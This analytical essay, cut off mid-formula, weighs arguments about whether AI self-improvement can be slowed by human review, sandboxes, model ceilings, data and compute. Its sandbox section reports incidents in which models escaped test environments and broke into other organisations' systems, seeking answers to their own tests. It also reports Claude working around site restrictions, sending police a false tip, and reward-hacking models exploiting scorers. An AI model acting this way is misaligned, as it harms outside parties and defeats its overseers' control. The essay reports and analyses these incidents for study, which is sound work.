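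Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they can merge. In a retrospective check, it found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool clearly adds something to human review. Whether it could replace human review depends on how many of the bugs that people catch it would also catch. A company could find out by having people and the tool review the same changes independently.

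Research results are harder to check than code, but agents can do part of the checking here too. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to rerun a published paper's code on its data, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Agents could repeat an experiment several times before a person looks at it. The person would still have to judge whether the experiment answered the question and whether the answer mattered.

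A better record would also let people check less. If audits found serious faults in only one change in 10,000, a company might inspect a random sample instead of everything. It would be more cautious with changes that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or starting an expensive training run. But companies also review work to catch anything a model is trying to hide, and a good record is less reassuring there because a model could behave well until it had an opportunity to misbehave. As agents improve, companies will probably review less for quality, but they may keep reviewing for safety as long as they are willing to accept the delay.

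### Horizons, corrections and questions

AISI interviewed experts about what stops AI from automating most mental work and identified eight limitations, including poor performance on long tasks, on tasks that are hard to verify and in messy environments, and a lack of original insight. It also suggested signs that would indicate progress, such as AI winning competitions judged by people (essay prizes, for example), AI getting papers into leading journals, or more of its hypotheses holding up when tested. The last sign is probably the most useful for research, because a well-written paper can impress a judge without being right.

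The 80% time horizon on real research work is the number to watch for long projects. The latest value, from Naam's comparison, is about 12 minutes at OpenAI. The premise fails at about eight hours, a 40-fold increase, because a person could then hand out work in the morning and find most of it done the next day. Reaching that point would take about 19 months if the internal horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and about 37 months if it doubled every seven, but the internal horizon has recently grown much more slowly than METR's trend. AI companies can measure this horizon from their own records, and they should report how many of the failed tasks a person could have completed.

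How often people have to correct an AI matters for both long projects and review. In May 2026, by Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. The other 24% failed, needed correction or had no clear result. If that share fell to 5%, one person could oversee 20 such sessions and expect to step in about once, and the need for constant supervision would no longer limit the work much. A Claude model judged the sessions, and corrections could also become rarer because people had stopped looking closely, so a company should have experts audit a random sample of the uncorrected sessions. Only the companies have the logs, but they could let an outside evaluator such as METR check them.

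The best measure of judgement is the share of research projects whose question an AI chose. OpenAI says that people set its priorities, which implies a share near zero there. The premise fails if AI chooses the question in at least a tenth of a company's projects and those projects turn out as well as the rest. Companies would need to record who proposed each question before the work begins, because people tend to remember good ideas as their own. Outsiders can run a smaller test by mixing questions from AI and from researchers, asking experts to choose which to fund without knowing who proposed them, and then paying for the work to see which choices were right.

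## Sandboxes and limited access to tools

Experimenters usually run self-improving systems in isolated environments, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. A sceptic can argue that a system confined this way, even one with good judgement, can't gather the chips and data that runaway self-improvement needs or change anything that matters.

### What one sandbox let through

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the Chinese company Alibaba that learns to work in an unfamiliar field without human experts. They tested it on a benchmark that simulates a law firm with 9,288 files. A typical task is to find all the firm's intellectual property cases that ended in a settlement.

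Recursa uses the same model as both solver and learner. Solvers attempt the tasks, and learners review what went wrong, edit the solvers' written instructions and reusable skills, and have the solvers try again. A learner keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. It can also split the tasks among other learners and merge their edits, and it leaves notes about the learning process for later learners.

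The share of unseen tasks on which Recursa met every grading criterion rose from 30% to 55% with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. The test had only 100 tasks, so chance could explain a good part of the smaller gain but is unlikely to explain the larger one.

Zhu and colleagues did all of this under what they call strict isolation. The agents could not browse the web, and the team had downloaded all the data in advance. The agents could reach outside the sandbox only through controlled channels for model inference and training. Inside it, they could write and run Python code, call other agents, and rewrite their own instructions, skills and notes.

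Zhu and colleagues chose to keep Recursa's model and scaffold fixed in these experiments, though the sandbox didn't prevent Recursa from changing its own model. They describe extending self-improvement to both as ongoing work. The sandbox already has a channel for training, so that step may not require wider access to the outside world. The team also supplied what the agents couldn't fetch, including the files, the computing power and a larger model to grade the answers.

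### Harm outside, speed inside

The premise combines the claim that confinement limits the harm an agent can do outside the laboratory with the claim that it limits how fast AI improves. A sandbox can do a great deal to prevent harm while hardly affecting the speed of improvement.

A developer's self-improvement loop needs training code, a current model, chips, data and some way to score the results. The developer already has these and can let its agents use them without connecting anything to the internet. A program acting alone might first have to escape and gather resources, but an AI company's agents don't, because people at the company buy the chips and give the agents access.

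Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This makes it harder for an agent on a cluster to reach anyone else's computers, but it would not stop the agent from training the next Claude there if Anthropic allowed it to.

Some restrictions slow research. An agent without web access can't read a paper published this morning unless somebody downloads it, and an agent waiting for permission gets nothing done. These delays lengthen each cycle of improvement without reducing what it achieves. If a new model takes six months to build and security checks add another month, the pace drops by about 14%.

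If AI shortened the six months of building to two weeks, the same month of checks would take up two-thirds of the cycle. So checks that take a fixed amount of time give the sceptic a better argument than the sandbox itself does. That argument works only if companies keep them even when the checks become the main source of delay.

### How companies widened access

Early coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot in 2021, suggested code, and a programmer decided whether to run it. Later agents ran the code themselves and acted on the results. Anthropic released one such agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before then. Anthropic's leadership now puts the share above 90%, counting scripts and experimental code.

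Agents then moved from writing code to working on training. In early 2026 Anthropic's researchers were using Claude to find out why a training run kept crashing, and later that year OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model. Anthropic counts setting up infrastructure as part of the engineering behind a frontier model, so an agent that takes over that engineering will eventually work on live systems.

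Agents also delegate to one another. This seems to have helped Recursa, which reached 55% with several learners but only 43% on the same tasks with one.

Companies gave agents this access because agents are more useful with it, so no agent had to break out of a sandbox to get it. A customer who pays for an agent wants a finished job, and that often requires letting the agent use real files and accounts. Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as already moving from research prototypes to deployed systems.

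Asking permission also takes more of people's time as the number of agents grows. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. If each agent asked for permission every ten minutes and a person needed one minute to answer, every employee would get about 150 requests a day and spend two and a half hours on them. At ten agent workdays per human workday, answering requests would take the entire day.

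Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate approval decisions. Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents outgrew traditional ways of controlling access. It now runs its most autonomous agents either in sandboxes or under classifiers, automatic systems that assess what an agent is trying to do. An agent under a classifier can take many actions without a person approving each one.

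A company can also restrict its customers more than itself. In June 2026 Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models). Futurism reports that Anthropic planned to hide these limits from users but agreed to make them visible after protests. Lambert called the loss of access "appalling", according to Fortune (2026). Outside researchers who ran into these limits could easily underestimate how much AI research the same models do at the company that built them.

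### When confinement failed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the software developer Willison (2026), a model had apparently been looking for the solutions to its own test. CBS News reports that OpenAI found three more incidents within days.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had not escaped, because they already had an open internet connection, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August, dating from January, in records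 that its first review had missed.

These failures weaken the claim that confinement limits harm, but they are much weaker evidence about the speed of improvement. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had always stuck to its assigned exercise, had not tried to coordinate with other agents, and had not hidden its actions. Anthropic was judging its own product, though METR is investigating the incidents independently. An agent that steals the answers to a test gets a better score without becoming more capable. In a self-improvement loop that keeps whatever scores highest, such escapes would slow real progress.

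On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases that were milder but closer to everyday work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes how Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

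Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from finishing a task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. Developers can't simply train persistence away, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is no use on a long project. They need agents that can tell a technical obstacle from a rule.

Better training may make agents less likely to escape their sandboxes. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while none of the public models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. If cheating in training is a major cause of escapes, developers who reduce it will get agents they can trust with more access, which would weaken the premise.

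### Restrictions that came back

After the October report, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the measure will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic had already paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models over the summer, along with some of its riskier reinforcement learning. Starting in April, before any of the incidents came to light, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

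This is good evidence for people who defend the premise, because it shows that a company in a race will sometimes narrow access even when doing so takes research time. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed a public letter, quoted by CBS News, saying that society may need "the option to buy time". The reason for the restrictions should grow stronger as models become more capable.

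But the summer restrictions were short. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed external cybersecurity tests after a pause of "several weeks", Reuters reports, and had restarted most of its reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping". The October restriction may last longer, but it applies to evaluations. An agent doesn't need the live web to write training code or run experiments on its developer's cluster.

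Governments could make restrictions last. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies.

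The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a hypothetical company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or about two weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure. The Act also exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Even if it does, the Commission is asking about breaches of other organisations' systems, so a company could satisfy it with stronger sandboxes and still let agents train models inside them.

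An agreement among companies would do more to slow the loop. Without one, a company that requires human approval for every training run falls behind its competitors. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace, and wants one as soon as possible. If such an agreement limited what agents may do inside a company, the premise could hold as long as the agreement lasted.

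### Permissions, access and incidents

The most important thing to watch is how much computing power an agent can commit to a training run without a person's approval. Anthropic left this out of its August account of its controls. The closest public figure is the roughly $18,000 its agents spent testing their own hypotheses in a safety project that people had set up. Lambert estimates that the local improvements agents make today use less than $1 million of computing a day, so the premise fails if an agent may commit $1 million in a day without approval. The companies could publish their rules on this.

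The share of internal agents with network access is also worth tracking, as long as companies count the internet and the training cluster separately. Anthropic's internal evaluations have had no live internet access since October, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a figure for the agents that do everyday work. Isolation is no longer normal practice once more than half of agent hours include access to the training cluster, even if none include internet access. Companies can calculate this share from their access logs, and an outside evaluator could check the result. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which the company had shared with METR.

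Confinement can be judged by the rate of incidents and the time it takes to detect them. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate comes from cybersecurity tests of models without their usual safeguards, so it probably overstates the risk in ordinary work. The delays are more worrying. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after Claude sent it. Because an agent can do a lot in a day, confinement fails if incidents typically go unnoticed for longer than that. By this standard, it has already failed in Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic now has a classifier that blocks suspected escapes as they happen and alerts a person, which could cut the delay to minutes. Developers can best measure both the rate and the delay, though the organisations that agents break into will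 sometimes notice an incident first.

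## Ceilings set by the underlying model and its data

Even agents with all the access they could use still run on a model that somebody trained, largely on text and examples that people made. Sceptics base three arguments on this. The first is that a scaffold can't make an agent more capable than its frozen model allows. The second is that reinforcement learning, which produced many of the recent gains in reasoning, only brings out abilities the base model already has. The third is that a model trained on its own output can't gain anything without new information from outside. These arguments need separate answers because a company can escape a frozen model's limits by installing a newer model, but extra training can't make up for missing information.

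### What a frozen model holds in reserve

The claim about frozen models is false if taken literally, because a language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so no answer is strictly beyond it. The ceiling is a practical one, which rules out answers so unlikely that they wouldn't appear in any number of attempts a company could afford. A good scaffold raises that ceiling by splitting a task into parts, testing each part and keeping notes.

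Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much ability a small model has but does not normally use. They gave 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, to Qwen3-4B-Base, an open base model with about 4 billion weights, and to a copy they had trained with reinforcement learning. In a single attempt, the base model solved 10.0% of the problems and the trained copy solved 19.3%. The base model's score rose to 13.2% when they forced it to begin every answer with "Alright", the trained copy's usual opening. That is about a third of the gain from training, and any scaffold could add the word.

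They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained copy's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Simple rules did much worse. Inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit, and a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability brought no gain on these problems. So a scaffold could reach part of the reserve, but most of it depended on a small number of token choices the base model rarely made on its own.

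A scaffold can also store what it learns outside the weights, which is how Recursa improved while its model stayed the same. This works for facts and procedures that fit in a file, but probably less well for skills that take long practice, since people can't learn those from notes either.

A frozen model gains less from revising its own work than one might hope. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology and did less for accuracy. But the survey also cites a finding by Snell and colleagues that using extra computing for search and revision can improve results more than using a larger model. A frozen model does have a ceiling, but its height is hard to determine, and a company that trains its own models has no reason to stay under it for long.

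### A worked example of pass@k

The claim about reinforcement learning is more serious because it concerns training itself. The usual method reinforces successful attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. It is therefore natural to suspect that reinforcement learning can make a rare success common but can't produce the first one.

Researchers test the suspicion with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

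pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. The average score over the two problems depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
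| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks five times better with one attempt, but the base model is ahead with 14 or more because it still finds B occasionally and the trained model doesn't.

### When base models caught up

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025). The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

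A lucky guess can also produce a right answer, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 24 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. The team also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did widen the range of problems a model could solve, but they left open whether much more reinforcement learning would also do this.

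The sceptic can fairly say these training runs taught the models little that was new, but the runs also left a lot of ability unused. On problems like those in the training set, the trained models' single-attempt scores were more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Even if reinforcement learning can never pass that ceiling, better methods could bring single-attempt scores much closer to it. Going from one success in 256 attempts to success every time also makes a large practical difference when no program can pick out the one good attempt.

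Pass@k can't prove that an ability is absent. If a model fails all k attempts, then at 95% confidence we can rule out only success rates above roughly 3/k, which is 1.2% for 256 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024. At either sample size, an ability that appears once in 5,000 attempts would usually look the same as one the model lacks.

### Longer training and wider comparisons

ProRL's developers, who devised a method for unusually long reinforcement learning, replied in 2025 that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models, including the second version of ProRL, with the models they were trained from, using physics and mathematics tests.

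Yang separated three ways a model's score can rise. The model may finish more answers before it runs out of tokens, it may be right more often when it finishes, or it may solve problems that its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang subtracts the problems that only the starting model solved from this last group and calls the result "reach". Under tight token limits, finishing in time accounted for 82% of the change in score. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets.

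Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about one time in 17. Yang therefore gave the starting models 56 more attempts at 121 problems that only the trained models had solved, and the starting models solved 87. Yang checked 144 such problems in total, and only five turned out to be real physics that the starting model had got wrong every time.

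ProRL v2 accounted for two of those five, but training length did not predict reach across the recipes. Yang's definition of reach also affects ProRL v2 more than the others, because it counts a problem only if the starting model finished all eight attempts, and ProRL v2's starting model often ran out of tokens. If those unfinished problems counted, ProRL v2's reach on physics would be 6.7 points. Yang's starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, so there may have been less for reinforcement learning to add.

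Smaller studies mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training and found that the base model could solve every one within 64 attempts. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning rarely enabled a model to solve problems the base model had never solved in 64 attempts, and that neither a different reward nor more training changed this.

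### Gains that the average hides

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it gains new abilities, if it loses more old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training has this effect. A typical run makes eight attempts at each problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about an eighth, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model favour fewer kinds of solution, which can reduce its success on other problems.

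They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Some of this change could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 46% of the time, so the problem would often look newly solvable, or newly lost, on a second test.

The experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues is more convincing. They trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, which lifted pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This can work even with no correct answers to reinforce, because training makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. A method they built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems,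 and they tested only models of about 7 billion weights.

### Building a new skill from old ones

Comparing released models can't show what their earlier training included, so other researchers have built artificial tasks in which they control which skills a model is trained on. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings.

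*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a similar result on a number puzzle. The experimenters removed every puzzle whose solution has the form A/B + C or a longer form that builds on it. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely used them on the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, the model learned to produce the removed patterns.

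*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that had each separate skill but didn't learn to chain them together until the experimenters added some two-part examples to its earlier training. Qu proposes reconciling the conflicting results by measuring, before training starts, whether the model has the component skills and whether it ever samples a complete solution. In Qu's experiments on three small models, a model could have every component skill and still learn nothing if it never sampled a complete solution. Adding a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills was enough for it to start learning.

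A modest improvement on each step can make a model much more likely to solve a long problem. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it produces a complete solution once in 1,024 attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the model solves fewer than 1% of such problems. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 80%, that share rises to about 60%.

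In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that several more sophisticated training methods failed on a network search task because the base model never succeeded, but adding easier problems to the training set eventually got the model to solve the hard ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards on families of programming problems it had never solved. When training started with partial credit and only later required complete solutions, the model made little progress for a long time and then suddenly reached near-perfect accuracy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports more consistent gains in pass@256 from giving a little teacher guidance on problems just out of reach.

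Reinforcement learning, as companies ordinarily use it on open models, seems mostly to bring out abilities the model already has. It can produce new combinations of skills when someone sets up the training so that a first success is within the model's reach. Automated researchers could do this setup wherever they can generate easier versions of a task and check the results. The evidence for a ceiling comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and only frontier companies can run the same tests on their own much larger models.

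### A model alone with its own output

The most general argument uses a theorem from information theory. Let W be the state of the world, M₀ a model, and M₁ a successor trained only on what M₀ produces. The data-processing inequality then says that

I(W; M₁) ≤ I(W; M₀),

where I measures how much the model reveals about the world. A copy of a copy can't contain more news than the original. The result holds exactly, provided that everything about the world that reaches M₁ comes through M₀. This excludes fresh data, a program that tests the answers against anything outside, and a person who picks out the good ones.

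The theorem limits how much information a closed system can gain, but not how skilled it can become. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a program that has the rules and learns to play brilliantly has gained no information in the theorem's sense. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in four hours by playing against itself. A closed system can therefore get much better at working out the consequences of what it knows, but it can't discover facts that don't follow from that knowledge. AI research needs many such facts, including whether a training method that works on a small model still works on a large one.

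In practice, models trained in a closed loop, each on text written by the last, can get worse. Suppose a rare idea appears in one in 1,000 of a model's texts. If a successor learns from 1,000 texts that the model wrote, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idea. If the successor only reproduces what it saw, the idea is permanently lost. Over many generations, the rare material disappears, a process researchers call model collapse.

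In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) cite two main results on training models with synthetic data. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that successive generations of models deteriorate as their own output contaminates their training data. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of synthetic data can trigger collapse, meaning that a larger training set stops improving the model. Keeping some original data in every generation prevents rare ideas from vanishing permanently, but the second result suggests that this isn't enough to make the synthetic data useful.

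These results describe training on model output with little or no filtering. But if a checker accepts one answer in 1,000, each acceptance supplies about 10 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000) that the model alone did not have. A company that generates a million mathematics problems and keeps only those with verified answers is no longer running the closed loop that the theorem describes.

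### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang look for a different kind of barrier. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He concluded that machines below a critical size build successors simpler than themselves, while larger machines can build more complex ones. A machine above that size needs a working body and a description of that body to build from.

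Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that self-improving AI faces a similar threshold. To improve itself completely without outside help, a system would have to form, read and use an adequate description of its own workings, which they call introspection. They construct such a program with Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". These models can report on some of their own behaviour but have neither complete access to their own weights nor authority to change them.

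The paper calls the threshold a hypothesis and gives no number for it. It describes its claim about current models as an assessment of their design that doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. The undecidability result is less discouraging than it sounds, because it applies just as much to human engineers, who still improve programs by testing each change.

A company can probably get around the threshold as well. Its training code, data and model weights are all files that an agent could open, so an agent working on the next model doesn't need to examine itself. The threshold would limit a system that had to improve alone, using only what it could perceive of itself, but AI companies don't have to build such a system.

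### Where outside information comes from

The theorems leave out every source of correction that AI companies use. Running a program shows whether it does what it should. A proof checker separates valid deductions from invalid ones, although it adds no facts about the world. Experiments show how models behave under a new training method, and users bring problems and complaints that no model would have invented.

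Some definitions of self-improvement allow outside help. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that the loop run without continuous human supervision, but allow it to include teacher models, verifiers and other outside components. They describe data from tools and simulators as something a model acquires by trial and error. Chen and colleagues find that papers on models correcting themselves unaided have become rare, and that almost every new system relies on some external signal.

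An outside signal helps only with what it measures, and models can learn to game it. When Yang tried to reward a model for setting up physics problems correctly, the model learned to exploit the scorer instead. Some signals, such as experiments on new training methods, are also slow and expensive. So the argument from information theory shows that the loop can learn new facts no faster than its tests, experiments and users supply them, but not that self-improvement must stop.

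### Is there enough data?

The sceptic can now argue that useful outside information is scarce. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, makes this case, drawing on several people who work on AI. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that each take experience to learn, from designing experiments to running large computing clusters. Much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the recordings would take months and the first attempt wouldn't work. He thinks such delays could add several years.

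Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI models, told Transformer that human expertise limits how fast this work can go. To train models against attempts to hijack them with hidden instructions, for instance, the company needs specialists in such attacks, and few good ones are available. McIntyre says companies that rush will "just produce slop".

AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses, they use around 20% of their computing to generate data. This spending shows that data is valuable and that companies can buy more of it, but not how much faster they could get it by paying more.

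Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, replied in September 2026, arguing mainly that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data. A forecast of a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips, assumes that AI finds ways to learn more from the data it has, not that training data keeps growing. People show that this is possible, since today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

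That gap may take a long time to close. For illustration, if models needed half as much data each year, reaching human efficiency would take 17 to 20 years, and with a tenfold improvement each year it would take five or six. Automated research might shorten this, but it would have to start before models were anywhere near as efficient as people. Forethought also admits that it's unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved so far, and that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. These admissions weaken its main point considerably, because the trend can't be safely extrapolated until someone has measured it.

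Forethought describes two obstacles that would appear once AI surpassed human researchers. The first is a "human-quality ceiling". Companies now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations or by turning existing software into exercises. To surpass the best experts, AI would have to create better examples than any that exist. The second is a "paradigm tax". Models understand today's methods so well because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, and a method newly invented by an AI would have no such literature. The AI could write papers about its method, but a few wouldn't replace that literature.

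Forethought expects these costs to slow each step by a similar factor, and so to delay an explosion without preventing it. In its example, an advance that would have taken four months takes six, and the next one takes six weeks instead of a month. Progress still speeds up. This depends on the factor staying constant. If each step would otherwise take a share q of the time of the one before, and the handicap from missing data grows by a factor h at each step, progress accelerates only when

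q × h < 1.

In Forethought's example, q is 1/4, so the handicap could almost quadruple at each step and progress would still accelerate. If q were 0.8, a handicap that grew by 30% at each step would stop the acceleration. The handicap might grow if each new method were harder to test than the last, or shrink if models came to need fewer examples.

The two sides disagree less about the period before AI matches human researchers. Forethought grants that a lack of data might significantly delay that moment, particularly for skills such as research taste, which few existing examples demonstrate. This is much of what Reed argues. AI companies have an obvious source of I(W; M₁) for skills they can observe in their own offices, because every experiment and every correction by a researcher leaves a record. Learning other jobs would require data that belongs to other companies, and a shortage of that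 data would slow the spread of AI more than it would slow AI research.

### From one model to a sequence of models

A limit on what one model can do doesn't necessarily limit its successors. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. With a reliable checker, a company can run the model thousands of times, keep the successes, and train the next model to produce such solutions on the first try. The next model learns from the old model combined with search and a checker, which is stronger than the old model alone. Forethought calls this iterated distillation and amplification. The next model can then search from a higher starting point and may find solutions that its predecessor would almost never have sampled.

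AI can also raise the ceiling without supplying training data, by improving the training algorithm, the chips or the network design. The successor may be a new model whose weights aren't derived from the old one's. The results on reinforcement learning don't cover this route, because they compare a model with the same model after more training.

The ceiling on one model could still become a ceiling for the whole sequence in several ways. Every generation might depend on something the loop can't produce, such as new demonstrations from a fixed number of human experts. The checker might stay the same, so that later models perfect what it can measure and improve at little else. Or the gains might shrink so quickly that their total stays finite, as in a chain reaction with k below 1, even though no single model reaches a hard limit.

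### Reach, transfer and human data

The test for reinforcement learning is whether it produces skills that the base model wouldn't show in any feasible number of attempts. Yang's highest figure is 2.1 percentage points, measured against only eight attempts. The premise fails if training lets a model reliably solve at least 10% of the problems that its base model failed 1,000 times, without using solutions written by people or by a stronger model. The problems should be newer than the base model's training data, and people should check the reasoning. Anyone with a few open models and enough computing power can run this test, but only the companies that build frontier models have access to the base versions.

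The useful measure for a scaffold is how much of its gain remains when the model is changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent kept all of its gain on a newer model. If at least half of a scaffold's gain typically lasts through two new generations of models, improvements will accumulate as models get better, and a frozen model won't limit the self-improvement loop for long. If new models come with the same tricks built in, the scaffold's gain will shrink towards zero. Any developer with paid access to the old and new models can run the comparison.

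The last indicator is how much performance a company gets from each unit of human-made data. Nobody has published a trend for frontier models, and Forethought's comparison with human learning gives only a rough starting point. The premise that data is scarce fails if two consecutive models from one company each beat their predecessor at AI research after training on a tenth as much new human-made data. The count should include demonstrations, expert grading and hand-built practice environments, including any used to train a teacher model. Only the companies have these records, though academic groups could measure the same quantity on small models trained from scratch.

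## Computing power for experiments and time to train

An AI company with plenty of data still has to find out which of its ideas work, usually by training a model and looking at the result. If better software lets AI systems that do research run on a tenth of the computing power, the company can run ten times as many of them on the same chips, but it doesn't get any more chips for their experiments. The sceptic expects untested ideas to pile up, so that adding more of these researchers soon achieves little.

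The way companies divide their computing power supports this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and the final training runs of its products only 10%. Chinese companies seem to have similar ratios. Companies presumably wouldn't use so much computing power for experiments if careful thought could replace most of them, though in 2024 people still had to do nearly all of that thinking.

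### A formula with a ceiling

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let K be the computing power for experiments, L the research labour (human or AI), and Y the pace of software progress, with all three equal to 1 today. Then

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on computing power and ρ measures how well one input can stand in for the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and enough researchers could do without chips altogether. As ρ approaches 0, more researchers always help, but each doubling multiplies output by the same modest factor. Below 0 the two are complements, and a fixed supply of one puts a ceiling on what the other can achieve. (Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.)

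Take ρ = −0.2 and a = 0.5, and hold K at its present level. As L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, so output approaches

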